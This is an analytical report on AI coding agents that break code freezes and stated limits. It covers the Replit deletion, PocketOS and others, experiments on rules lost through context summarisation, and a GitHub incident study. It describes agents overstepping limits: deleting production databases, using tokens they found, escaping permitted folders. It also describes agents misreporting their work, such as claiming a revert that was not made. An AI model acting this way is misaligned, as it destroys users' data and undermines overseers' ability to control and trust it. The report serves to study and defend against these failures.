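6. The database received a command with a valid password. It had no information about Lemkin's freeze and no reason to refuse.

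The freeze could therefore work only by influencing what the model chose to do. Research on how models forget prohibitions may help explain why it failed, but the deletion also required a harness and a database that would carry out whatever the model chose.

The agent worked in response to messages, so Lemkin could have prevented further changes by sending no more. But he wanted to keep discussing the app with it. SaaStr lists the lack of a planning-only mode among the main problems, because the agent could make changes during any conversation. This explains why Masad responded to the complaint about freezes by promising a chat-only mode.

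### How much Lemkin lost

According to the agent, the deletion removed about 1,200 executive records and about 1,200 company records. Lemkin recovered the data, apparently on the day he reported the loss. According to heise, he clarified that the records were real but the app was a demo. The Stack called the app a "pet project" and described "production" as a rather grand term for it.

SaaStr described the records as live business data, but its account does not mention any customers who lost service. The database was in production in that the live version of the app used it, but it is doubtful that anyone outside SaaStr depended on it. The incident is good evidence that an agent could delete live data on Replit, but much weaker evidence of how much such a deletion would harm an established business.

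Lemkin did lose time. heise reported a loss of around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says its team had spent 100 hours with the agent before the deletion. Since the rollback worked, much of what they built in those hours presumably survived. More of the lost time may have gone into checking the agent's work afterwards, but nobody has given a figure for that.

The outcome could easily have been worse. Lemkin initially believed that recovery was impossible, and someone who accepted the agent's answer might have rebuilt the database from scratch. On a busy app, even a successful rollback discards whatever customers entered after the point it restores.

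### What Replit changed

Replit's first change was to replace the shared database with separate ones. Tessl, which makes tools for AI-assisted development, reports that the feature arrived on the Monday after the incident, 21 July. It began as a beta, and heise reported that all apps would get it within a few weeks without any action by their owners.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only query a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. Under this permission restriction, the command the agent described in July 2025 would have damaged test data but not the live records.

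The changeover took more than a few weeks for some apps. Until 4 December 2025, Replit hosted development databases with an outside company, Neon. Owners of apps whose development databases are still on Neon must turn on a separate production database when they publish. Under the old system, someone who copied an app also copied its database connection, so both apps could change the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident. Its documentation still explains how to tell whether an app's development and production versions share a database.

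The agent can also affect production indirectly. When the owner publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one, so a column that the agent deleted in development can also disappear from production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production and waits for the owner's approval. But if the owner does not confirm that a column was renamed, Replit treats the old column as deleted, and its contents can be lost. The approval protects the data only if the owner understands the warning, and many customers chose Replit because they are not programmers.

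The restriction covers databases that Replit manages. If an owner instead connects an app to an outside database by storing that database's credentials in the project, the agent's access presumably depends on what those credentials allow.

Masad said Replit already had one-click restore. The Stack found the same function in Replit's introductory documentation, which stated that a rollback also reversed database changes. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) describes checkpoints that automatically capture the whole state of a project. Restoring a checkpoint limits the harm from a bad change but does not prevent the change.

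The documentation that The Stack quoted described rollback as affecting the development environment. In July 2025, rollback was enough to recover the live data because development and production shared one database. The two databases are now separate, so Replit lets users restore the development database to one of the agent's checkpoints and has a different procedure for production data. If an owner removes a production database, Replit's support staff can recover it for up to seven days afterward.

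SaaStr blames the false advice about recovery partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), a list of product changes, announced that the agent could now consult the documentation. An agent that looks up the rollback function is more likely to describe it correctly, although it can still skip the search or misread the result. The change addresses what the agent tells users after something goes wrong, but doesn't affect which commands it can run. In the same update, Replit redesigned the database screen so that people could more easily tell the development database from the production one.

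Of Replit's fixes, Plan mode came closest to a code freeze and took the longest to arrive. Replit (2025) announced it on 5 September, 47 days after Masad had promised it. Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, describes it as a way to keep the agent in an advisory role. According to Replit's *Plan mode*, users can ask questions and draw up a list of tasks without modifying the project's code or data. Users turn the mode on with a switch beside the chat box, and the agent begins to build when they approve a plan.

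This would have let Lemkin talk about the app without changing it, as he wanted, if the software actually prevents changes. The documentation does not explain how Replit enforces the mode. The harness might block every edit while the switch is on, which would be a freeze by permission. Or it might only instruct the model to plan, which would have the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze. The same distinction applies to planning modes in other coding products.

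In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a post on Replit's forum, Steve asked the agent whether Plan mode was certain to prevent changes. The agent answered that it was not, because the safety came from human review, and Steve concluded that the mode was too dangerous to use. But the agent's answer is generated text, like its account of the deletion, and deserves the same caution. A user cannot establish how a control works by asking the agent it is supposed to control. The agent also told Steve that planning was free, whereas Replit now charges for all work in Plan mode, according to its documentation, though the company may have changed its prices since then.

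Replit's *April 3, 2026* (2026), another list of product changes, gives firmer evidence that the switch has failed. It reports that turning on Plan mode after the first message previously did nothing and gave no warning. Someone who tried to stop changes halfway through a conversation, as Lemkin did, would have believed the mode was on, though the agent could still build. Replit fixed the fault but does not say how long it lasted or whether it caused unwanted changes.

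Replit's guidance on planning is also inconsistent. Another page of its documentation advises users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to tell Replit if they do not want it to start building. This again makes the freeze depend on an instruction. The two pages may describe different parts of the product, since the Plan switch is available only in the project editor.

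None of these fixes is a code freeze, meaning a set period with approved exceptions. The ban on changing production data is permanent, and Plan mode has no start or end date. SaaStr praised the fixes overall but wrote that a planning mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". An owner can keep a live app unchanged from Friday to Monday by not publishing during that time, since the agent's work reaches the live version only when the app is published. To protect the code in development as well, the owner would have to keep Plan mode on all weekend and approve nothing.

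## Why would an agent break a freeze it has been told about?

Nobody has established why Replit's agent ran its command, even though the agent said it had panicked. Researchers have since given other agents rules and recorded when the agents broke them.

A freeze notice can influence an agent only if the notice is in the model's context when the model chooses its next action. The model also has to recognise that the notice covers the action, and follow it even when the task seems to call for something else. The table shows how this could go wrong for a team that freezes its production systems from 15 December to 5 January.

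| Cause | Example | Is the notice in the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A developer mentions the freeze at the start of a long debugging session, and forty messages later the agent deploys its fix | Yes, but far back |
| Summarising | The harness shortens the conversation to a summary that lists the bug and the next steps but not the freeze | No longer |
| A new session or a sub-agent | The agent hands part of the job to a second agent and leaves the freeze out of the instructions | It never was |
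| Unclear scope | The notice forbids deployments, and the agent changes a setting on the live system | Yes, but its wording doesn't settle the case |
| The wrong environment | The agent clears out what it takes to be a test database, but the address belongs to production | Yes, but the agent concludes that it doesn't apply |
| Conflict with the task | The developer asks the agent to get the checkout page working, and only a forbidden deployment would do it | Yes, alongside a request that conflicts with it |

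### When the notice drops out of the context

An agent can start a second agent, called a sub-agent, to handle part of a job. The sub-agent's context contains only what the harness and the first agent put there. If the first agent writes "update the tables to match the new code" and leaves out the freeze, the sub-agent has a clear instruction and no reason to wait. A developer who opens a new session without repeating the freeze notice creates the same problem.

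Summaries cause a less visible loss. When a session grows too long for the model, the harness usually replaces the conversation with a model-written summary, a process developers call compaction. The agent keeps the same tools and credentials, and the user may not notice the change.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a rule much like Lemkin's. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. The harness summarised each session once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is often a word or part of one). The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions. After the summary, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

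The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a similar test on seven models from different developers. Each session contained a rule, a series of harmless tasks and then a request that would break the rule. With the whole conversation in the context, no model broke a rule in any of 189 trials. After the conversation was summarized once, they broke rules in 30% of trials. When Chen never gave them the rules, they took the forbidden action in 47% of trials.

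To check that the missing rule was responsible, Chen edited the summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rules in 60% of trials when the summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back. It also broke none in a long, unsummarised conversation. However, Chen set tight word limits on the summaries, which made omissions more likely. The models broke rules in 28% of trials with a 15-word limit and in 7% with a 300-word limit.

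The effect depended heavily on the rule. A summary raised violations by 33 percentage points for a rule against deploying outside one cloud region, by 14 for a rule against deleting a production database table, and not at all for a rule against switching off audit logs. Chen explains that models learn in training to refuse plainly dangerous actions, so they refuse them even without the rule. A freeze is closer to the region rule, because a deployment in December looks the same as one in November. If the notice disappears, the model has no other sign that the deployment is forbidden.

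Both experiments were designed to produce the failure. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) instead examined 44 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One language model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a summary, and another checked whether the summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions overall. They dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch.

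In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues report that summaries kept a far lower average of 17% of rules. But they inserted those rules into long conversations, many assembled from unrelated ones, and mostly used small models to write the summaries. The real sessions are a better guide to what happens to a developer's freeze notice, which would probably remain after one summary. Salle and colleagues did not measure what the agents in those sessions did after losing an instruction.

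A long session can involve many summaries, each written from the one before. In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt called for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

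Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can recover much of what it leaves out by reading the project's files, which show what the agent has built so far. But the files don't mention a freeze unless someone has recorded it there.

### When the notice is still there but far back

A rule may also lose some of its effect while it is still in the agent's context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, a model investigated why a web application's cache connections were timing out. It had tools for reading files, running commands and searching logs, all of which returned prepared text.

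At turn 2 (a turn is one user message and the model's response), the user told the model to read a policy file. The file contained three requirements, such as including the incident number INC-08453 in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After a few specific requests, the user repeatedly told the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a written summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against the rules.

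Gamage ran three versions of the experiment. The first had only the conversation. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, to see whether extra material weakened the rules. The third replaced these with roughly the same length of text describing 20 neutral monitoring tools, which helps separate the effect of added length from that of content. Only two models were tested on the third version, and the reported total of 4,416 trials appears to exclude its 360.

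In the first arm, Mistral Large 3 kept the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number in every trial. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay as the context grows while requirements persist, and that security rules are at risk because most of them are prohibitions. If this is right, an agent could gradually stop observing a freeze while still adding the correct ticket number to every response. A supervisor who checked for the ticket number would not notice the change.

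Only four of the 12 models have results for individual rules. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each of these models kept each rule at turns 5 and 25, without the added tool descriptions.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements** | | | | |
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
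| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| **Prohibitions** | | | | |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

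These results do not support such a general conclusion. Gamage tested the other four prohibitions on four models, and in 14 of the 16 combinations compliance stayed at or above 90% at all six depths. The exceptions were Mistral's compliance with the rules on code blocks and headers. Gemma followed every rule in every trial of this arm, and broke the bullet-point rule only twice when Gamage added the tool descriptions.

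Requirements did not always persist either. Qwen ended its summary with the audit tag in fewer than half the trials at every depth, and at turns 5 and 10 it broke that requirement more often than the ban on bullet points. Nemotron's compliance with all three requirements was poor at turn 5 but had improved by turn 25.

The results for all 12 models are also mixed, though they show only whether a model broke at least one rule of either kind. In the first arm, the share of trials with a broken rule rose between turn 5 and turn 25 for seven models, fell for three and stayed the same for two.

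The data better support the narrower conclusion that some models stop following a rule that goes against a strong habit as a conversation grows. A ban on bullet points and code blocks is harder to follow than a ban on the word "however", because models often use bullet points and code blocks when they summarise a technical incident. A freeze could well belong with the harder rules, because a coding agent that has found a fix would normally apply it. This is only an analogy, since all eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether compliance with rules about actions declines at the same rate.

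Wang and colleagues' results count somewhat against it. Their agent followed a rule about an action in every session until the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, whereas Gamage's conversations reached only about 35,000. But the message telling the agent to continue came only after the summary, so the earlier part of the session may have been an easier test.

It is also unclear why the bullet-point rule decayed. Gamage attributes this to the policy file competing with more and more text for the model's attention, but most of the models' providers do not expose the internal data needed to check this. In the third arm, neutral text of similar length had much less effect than the cloud-tool descriptions. Length accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the extra text seems to have mattered more than its length.

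### Copying earlier outputs, and restating the rule

Gamage also considers a rival explanation, that models copy their own earlier outputs. Once a model has included the incident number in several responses, it has examples to follow. Leaving out bullet points provides no such visible example. If the model mistakenly uses bullet points at turn 10, that response is still in the context at turn 16, and the model can copy it.

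Nemotron began its summary with "STATUS:" in 57% of trials at turn 5 and in all of them from turn 10. Gamage argues that copying cannot be the full explanation, because it should have kept compliance with requirements high from turn 5. This objection is weak, since a model needs some correct examples before it can copy them, and copying would produce roughly the pattern Nemotron showed. Gamage proposes replacing the earlier responses with fully compliant ones and testing the model at a late turn, but has not yet run this test.

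Copying would make the first breach of a freeze especially damaging, because the context would then contain a forbidden change that the agent had made and reported as progress. The second breach of Lemkin's freeze would fit this explanation, but also several others.

Gamage proposes restating the rule before compliance falls below half, which means every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. Gamage writes in the abstract that this restores compliance, but didn't test it in any arm of the experiment. Half is also far too low a compliance rate for a freeze, because one deletion can do the damage. Qwen's interval fits only the trials without the added tools. With the tools, Qwen kept the bullet-point rule in 10% of trials at turn 5, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late.

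Two experiments have tested reminders after a summary. When Wang and colleagues restated the email rule in the first message after the summary, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. Chen had the harness insert the exact rule after every summary, and none of the seven models broke it in 189 trials. The results may differ because the models and tasks were different. They may also differ because some of Wang and colleagues' summaries described deleting emails as the task, which contradicted the reminder.

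If copying is the main cause, a reminder may not be enough, because the bad examples remain in the context. It might then be better to start a new session that begins with the notice.

### Chat messages and policy files

Coding agents often work with a policy file, such as Lemkin's replit.md, which is a text file of standing instructions kept in the repository. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules in such files with rules in users' messages. It used 100 software projects, each with about seven turns and an average of 91 checks on whether the agent had followed its instructions. Scripts ran some of the checks, and a second agent ran the rest.

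All 11 models followed a smaller share of their instructions as the projects went on. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 82.4% in the first two turns and 76.2% in turns 9 and 10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.6% to 58.2%. GLM-5.2, the best model overall, still broke about a fifth of its instructions.

Averaged across the models, compliance with rules in the policy file declined less over successive turns than compliance with rules in users' messages. Agents had particular trouble when a user replaced one rule with another. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old rule, which was still in the conversation, interfered with the new one.

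This comparison is not entirely fair to users' messages, because the rules in the policy file never changed during a project, while users kept adding and replacing theirs. Wen and colleagues therefore took 30 of the projects and moved the policy-file rules into either the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the user's first message. Agents generally followed the rules best when they were left in the policy file, and did about equally well with the other two placements. The sample is small, and the experiment does not show why the file worked better.

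Gamage's rules also came from a file, but the model opened it once with a tool, after which the text was an old part of the conversation. A harness can instead load a policy file itself at the start of every session. Chen found that rules in a system message, which the harness did not summarise, lost none of their effect, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in a user's message. These results suggest that a freeze notice in a file is safest if the harness supplies it again after every summary.

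A freeze declared in chat has most of the weaknesses shown in these experiments. It is in a user's message, which the harness may summarise. It usually arrives partway through the work and replaces earlier permission to make changes, and agents handle such replacements badly. It also disappears when the session ends. This doesn't mean an agent will usually ignore the notice, but the user has no good way to tell when it has stopped having an effect.

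Putting the freeze in the policy file avoids several of these problems if someone edits the file when the freeze starts and ends. Wen and colleagues did not test how well agents respond when the file is edited mid-session. But the file is still only an instruction, and Lemkin's replit.md did not stop the agent.

### When the agent misjudges what the freeze covers

An agent can have the freeze notice in its context and still conclude that the notice doesn't apply. Suppose the notice reads "no deployments until 5 January", and a customer reports a wrong price. The agent could correct the price directly in the live database without deploying anything. The wording arguably permits this, although the team would probably call it a breach. The agent may also conclude that the freeze is already over if the harness doesn't supply today's date, because the model then has to guess it.

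The agent may also be wrong about which system it is changing. It has to infer this from clues such as a folder name or a comment in the code, which can be misleading. A settings file labelled "staging" may contain the address of the production database because a developer copied it in a hurry.

Because Replit's development and production environments shared a database, an agent that correctly identified its environment as development could still have deleted live data. These two causes are inferences from how agents get their information, and the experiments above did not measure them.

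### When the task conflicts with the freeze

Models also break rules they can repeat accurately, so better memory would not prevent every breach. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked seven models to write research proposals within fixed limits. In some runs, a simulated user then pressed for improvements over several turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the limits in a separate copy of the conversation, so the answer could not affect the proposal.

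The models restated the limits almost perfectly but often wrote proposals that broke them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs with both an accurate restatement and a proposal that broke the limits ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the exact rates are unreliable.

Opus scored about nine in ten of these proposals as only stretching a limit. Human raters found clear violations in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn. When Kruthof had the models review the limits at two checkpoints, some did better and others did not.

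Writing a proposal is very different from running commands, and stretching a limit is less serious than deleting a table. But a developer who writes "the checkout is still broken, keep going" applies similar pressure. The results also suggest that asking an agent whether a freeze is in force is a poor test of whether it will comply, because it may answer correctly and then break the freeze. Salle and colleagues add some evidence from programming tests, where the agents that cheated started before the first summary, when the rules were still in the context.

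Developers train agents to persist at difficult tasks, which may make this conflict worse. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for October, after internal safety tests. In some tests, the model continued a task without asking the user for permission, or relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

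The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent is supposed to respect a freeze, but a model that has learned to finish the job may treat it as another obstacle to get past, like a failed test or a missing file. OpenAI has not confirmed that greater persistence caused the problem. It plans to look for the cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

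Newer models are not always better at staying within their instructions. Helsinki Times reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model follows human instructions and intended goals. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than earlier OpenAI models to take unauthorised actions in simulations.

The press accounts of OpenAI's tests show that the company considered the problem serious enough to hold back a release. They give no failure rates and do not mention code freezes, so they don't show how often such an agent would break one. They also report that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes described its actions inaccurately, so a user who relied on its report might not find out that it had made a forbidden change.

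## What do incident reports show about agents breaching stated limits?

Experiments can show that an agent is able to break a rule, but developers' complaints are better evidence of what goes wrong in everyday work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses complaints collected from GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file about a program's faults. The paper is due to appear at ASE 2026, a software-engineering conference.

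### Failures reported on GitHub

The researchers took 16,586 issues from the public repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, narrowing the set to 789. The first author and two trained annotators read those and confirmed 547 failures, all from normal work with nobody attacking the agent.

They rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity. A high rating means the damage took extensive manual work to repair, and a critical rating means immediate, irreversible harm. The critical group includes a $2,400 bill for an oversized cloud database, so the label doesn't always mean an outage or lost data.

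| Type of failure | What the agent did | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Disregarded an explicit instruction to do something or not to do it | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleted code, data or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorisation bypass | Got around an access control, a list of forbidden actions or the edge of its permitted workspace | 100 | 18.3% |
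| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of the state of the work and overrode limits set earlier in the session | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Claimed, without evidence, to have done or checked something | 86 | 15.7% |

One incident can have several labels, so the rows overlap. The largest category includes both broken prohibitions and requests that the agent failed to carry out. Al Hasan and Biswas do not count these separately and have no category for freezes, so the exact number of incidents that resemble a broken freeze is unknown, but it is below 221.

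The bypasses are more relevant to freezes enforced through permissions. In one, an agent used a relative file path to leave the folder it was allowed to work in and edited another project's source code. But the paper's discussion also counts commands that an agent ran without the user's verification as bypasses, so some of the 100 may have involved no technical barrier.

A report from 30 September 2025 describes an instruction closer to a code freeze. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform for running programs on Cloudflare's network, and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited the service's configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that a comparison showed no changes, but the changes were still there.

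The agent also added a library for Amazon's storage service without checking that it would run on Cloudflare. This crashed the live service, and the developer had to do an emergency rollback. The addition was new code, which the instruction arguably allowed, so obeying the instruction might not have prevented the crash. A ban on releases would have covered the change, and the developer says the agent pushed its work without waiting for anyone to verify it.

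In another report, a developer asked an agent to find out why a request was failing with an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, found secrets in a settings file and put them into a command, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. The developer had presumably not thought of those secrets as accessible to the agent.

Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned causes to the incidents. The most common, in 244 of them, was that the agent put the task ahead of the user's instructions, which fits the conflict between task and rule that Kruthof found in research proposals. The assigned causes are weaker evidence than the counts because public issues rarely include a record of the agent's full session, and because they support some of their explanations with agents' confessions, like the Replit agent's.

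### Why 547 reports don't give a failure rate

Nobody knows how many sessions produced these reports, so they don't show how often agents fail. 547 failures would be alarming in 10,000 sessions but reassuring in 100 million. They make up 3.3% of the 16,586 issues, but that is only the share of complaints that met the researchers' definition.

Users also choose what to report. They are more likely to complain publicly about a deleted database than about an unwanted edit they quickly reversed. This may partly explain the high share of severe incidents, so the sample doesn't show that 60% of all failures are severe. Companies often handle failures privately, so many serious ones are probably missing too.

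The same problem undermines the paper's claim that agents "rarely fail safely". Nobody files an issue when an agent notices a conflict, stops and asks the user, because the agent hasn't failed, so a collection of failures can't show how often agents stop when they should.

Bug fixing and setup work account for over 65% of the incidents, and the paper says the risk rises with the agent's freedom to change things. That is plausible, but developers may just use agents more for those tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how likely a failure is for any kind of task.

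A few actively developed tools dominate the sample. Al Hasan and Biswas give Claude Code as an example and attribute its large share to its popularity and busy issue tracker. The counts therefore can't be used to rank companies' agents, and a tool whose maker collects complaints privately would look safer than it is.

The one hint of improvement in the reports is that contextual forgetting fell from 16 of the 99 failure labels in October 2025 to 7 of the 179 in December. The researchers suggest that models with longer context windows may explain the decline, but they could not check this because most issues do not consistently record the model's version.

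### Four later cases

Individual cases show in more detail what the agent could access and what might have stopped it. The table covers four that followed the Replit deletion.

| Case | Instruction given | Access held | Safeguard missing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Cost Explorer, December 2025 | No limit reported | An engineer's role with broader permissions than expected | Mandatory review by a colleague | Service returned after a reported 13 hours |
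| DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026 (in the press in March) | Delete only the new duplicates and leave production alone | Freedom to run infrastructure commands without asking | Deletion protection, and backups that did not depend on the database | Amazon restored a hidden copy in about 24 hours |
| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | Standing rules against unrequested destructive actions | A token for the owner's whole hosting account, which the agent found in a file | A delay before deletion, and a narrower token | The hosting company had recovered the data by 27 April |
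| Supabase, reported 30 July 2026 | No limit reported | A direct connection to the production database | A separate test database, and approval for risky commands | Partial, from backups and other sources |

Of the cases described here, only the Replit deletion involved a declared freeze. The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases are analogous because in each the agent had been told of a limit and exceeded it. The Amazon and Supabase cases are less similar. No account of them mentions a limit, so they only show what an agent can do with access to production.

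The PocketOS founder's account also mentions an earlier incident that resembles a freeze more closely than his own. In December 2025, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands, deleting files and stopping programs. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how the editor enforced its planning mode, which would mean that the software restriction failed as well as the instruction.

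### What the PocketOS agent found

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted its production data on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a database storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume belonged to production, and the deletion took nine seconds.

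This incident harmed outside customers, whereas nobody has shown that the Replit deletion did. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

Crane writes that the agent broke every safety rule it had. The agent's reply opens with what appears to be one of these rules, an order never to guess. It also quotes a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. The deletion clearly fell within that rule's purpose but not its quoted wording, because the agent deleted the volume by sending a web request to Railway rather than by using git, a program that tracks versions of code. Crane sums up Cursor's rule more broadly, as "don't run destructive operations". He says that PocketOS had project rules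 too, but does not list them.

The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, and would make the incident a case of acting on the wrong environment, but it deserves the same caution as any explanation an agent gives afterwards.

Accounts differ on how the agent got the credential. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS had given the agent access to Railway with a key, and that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources. Crane writes that the agent found the token in an unrelated file and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the agent found a token stored on the user's machine. Crane and Railway had opposing interests but agree that the agent found the token, so their version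 is more credible.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have created a safer token. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's had the broadest access. He adds that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

Both are partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but the limits Abdelwahab lists, except for a sign-in system for outside applications, restrict where a token works rather than what it can do. Crane had made his token to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the production service, even the narrowest token for the job could presumably still have been used to delete the production volume.

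The reports on recovery differ mainly because they describe different days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that he had restored a three-month-old backup and that Railway could not say whether it could recover the rest. Techzine also reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the latest months. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message Crane posted on 27 April saying that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab's later account says that the customer has all of it back. Crane's message supports that account, although he did not confirm in it that nothing was missing.

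Crane had also believed the deletion destroyed the volume's backups. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable on the customer's screen, and Railway keeps other copies at another site in case of disaster. He does not say which copy Railway used.

### When the agent and its user both misjudge a command

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a free teaching site for people who work with data. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how he lost its database while using Claude Code to set up a second site. He managed both with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file, which lists everything it currently manages. The deletion followed from a series of small steps:

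1. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one.
2. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev stopped it partway.
3. He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
4. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop and pointed it out to the agent.
5. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one. Terraform's list now described the production system.
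6. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything on the list, as a tidier way to finish. Grigorev let it run.

The command deleted the database, its snapshots and the rest of the production system. The database held two and a half years of coursework, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it.

Grigorev said in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had explicitly told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list first. His original post describes the aim but does not include those words. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that Claude Code has settings that make it ask before acting. Grigorev told Rootly he had been running it in a mode that skipped those checks.

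Grigorev also said that he saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and thought it made sense. The case is weak evidence that agents ignore limits. The agent destroyed what it had been told to leave alone, but Grigorev thought the command would remove only the duplicates, and the agent may have made the same mistake. A freeze notice forbidding changes to production might not have helped, because neither of them seems to have recognised that the command would change production.

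A misleading command also caused the Supabase deletion. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) relays a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a production database hosted by Supabase and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with an app's code. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which empties a scratch copy called a shadow database and then rebuilds the structure there from past changes to make a comparison. The command's name suggests only the harmless comparison. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied production.

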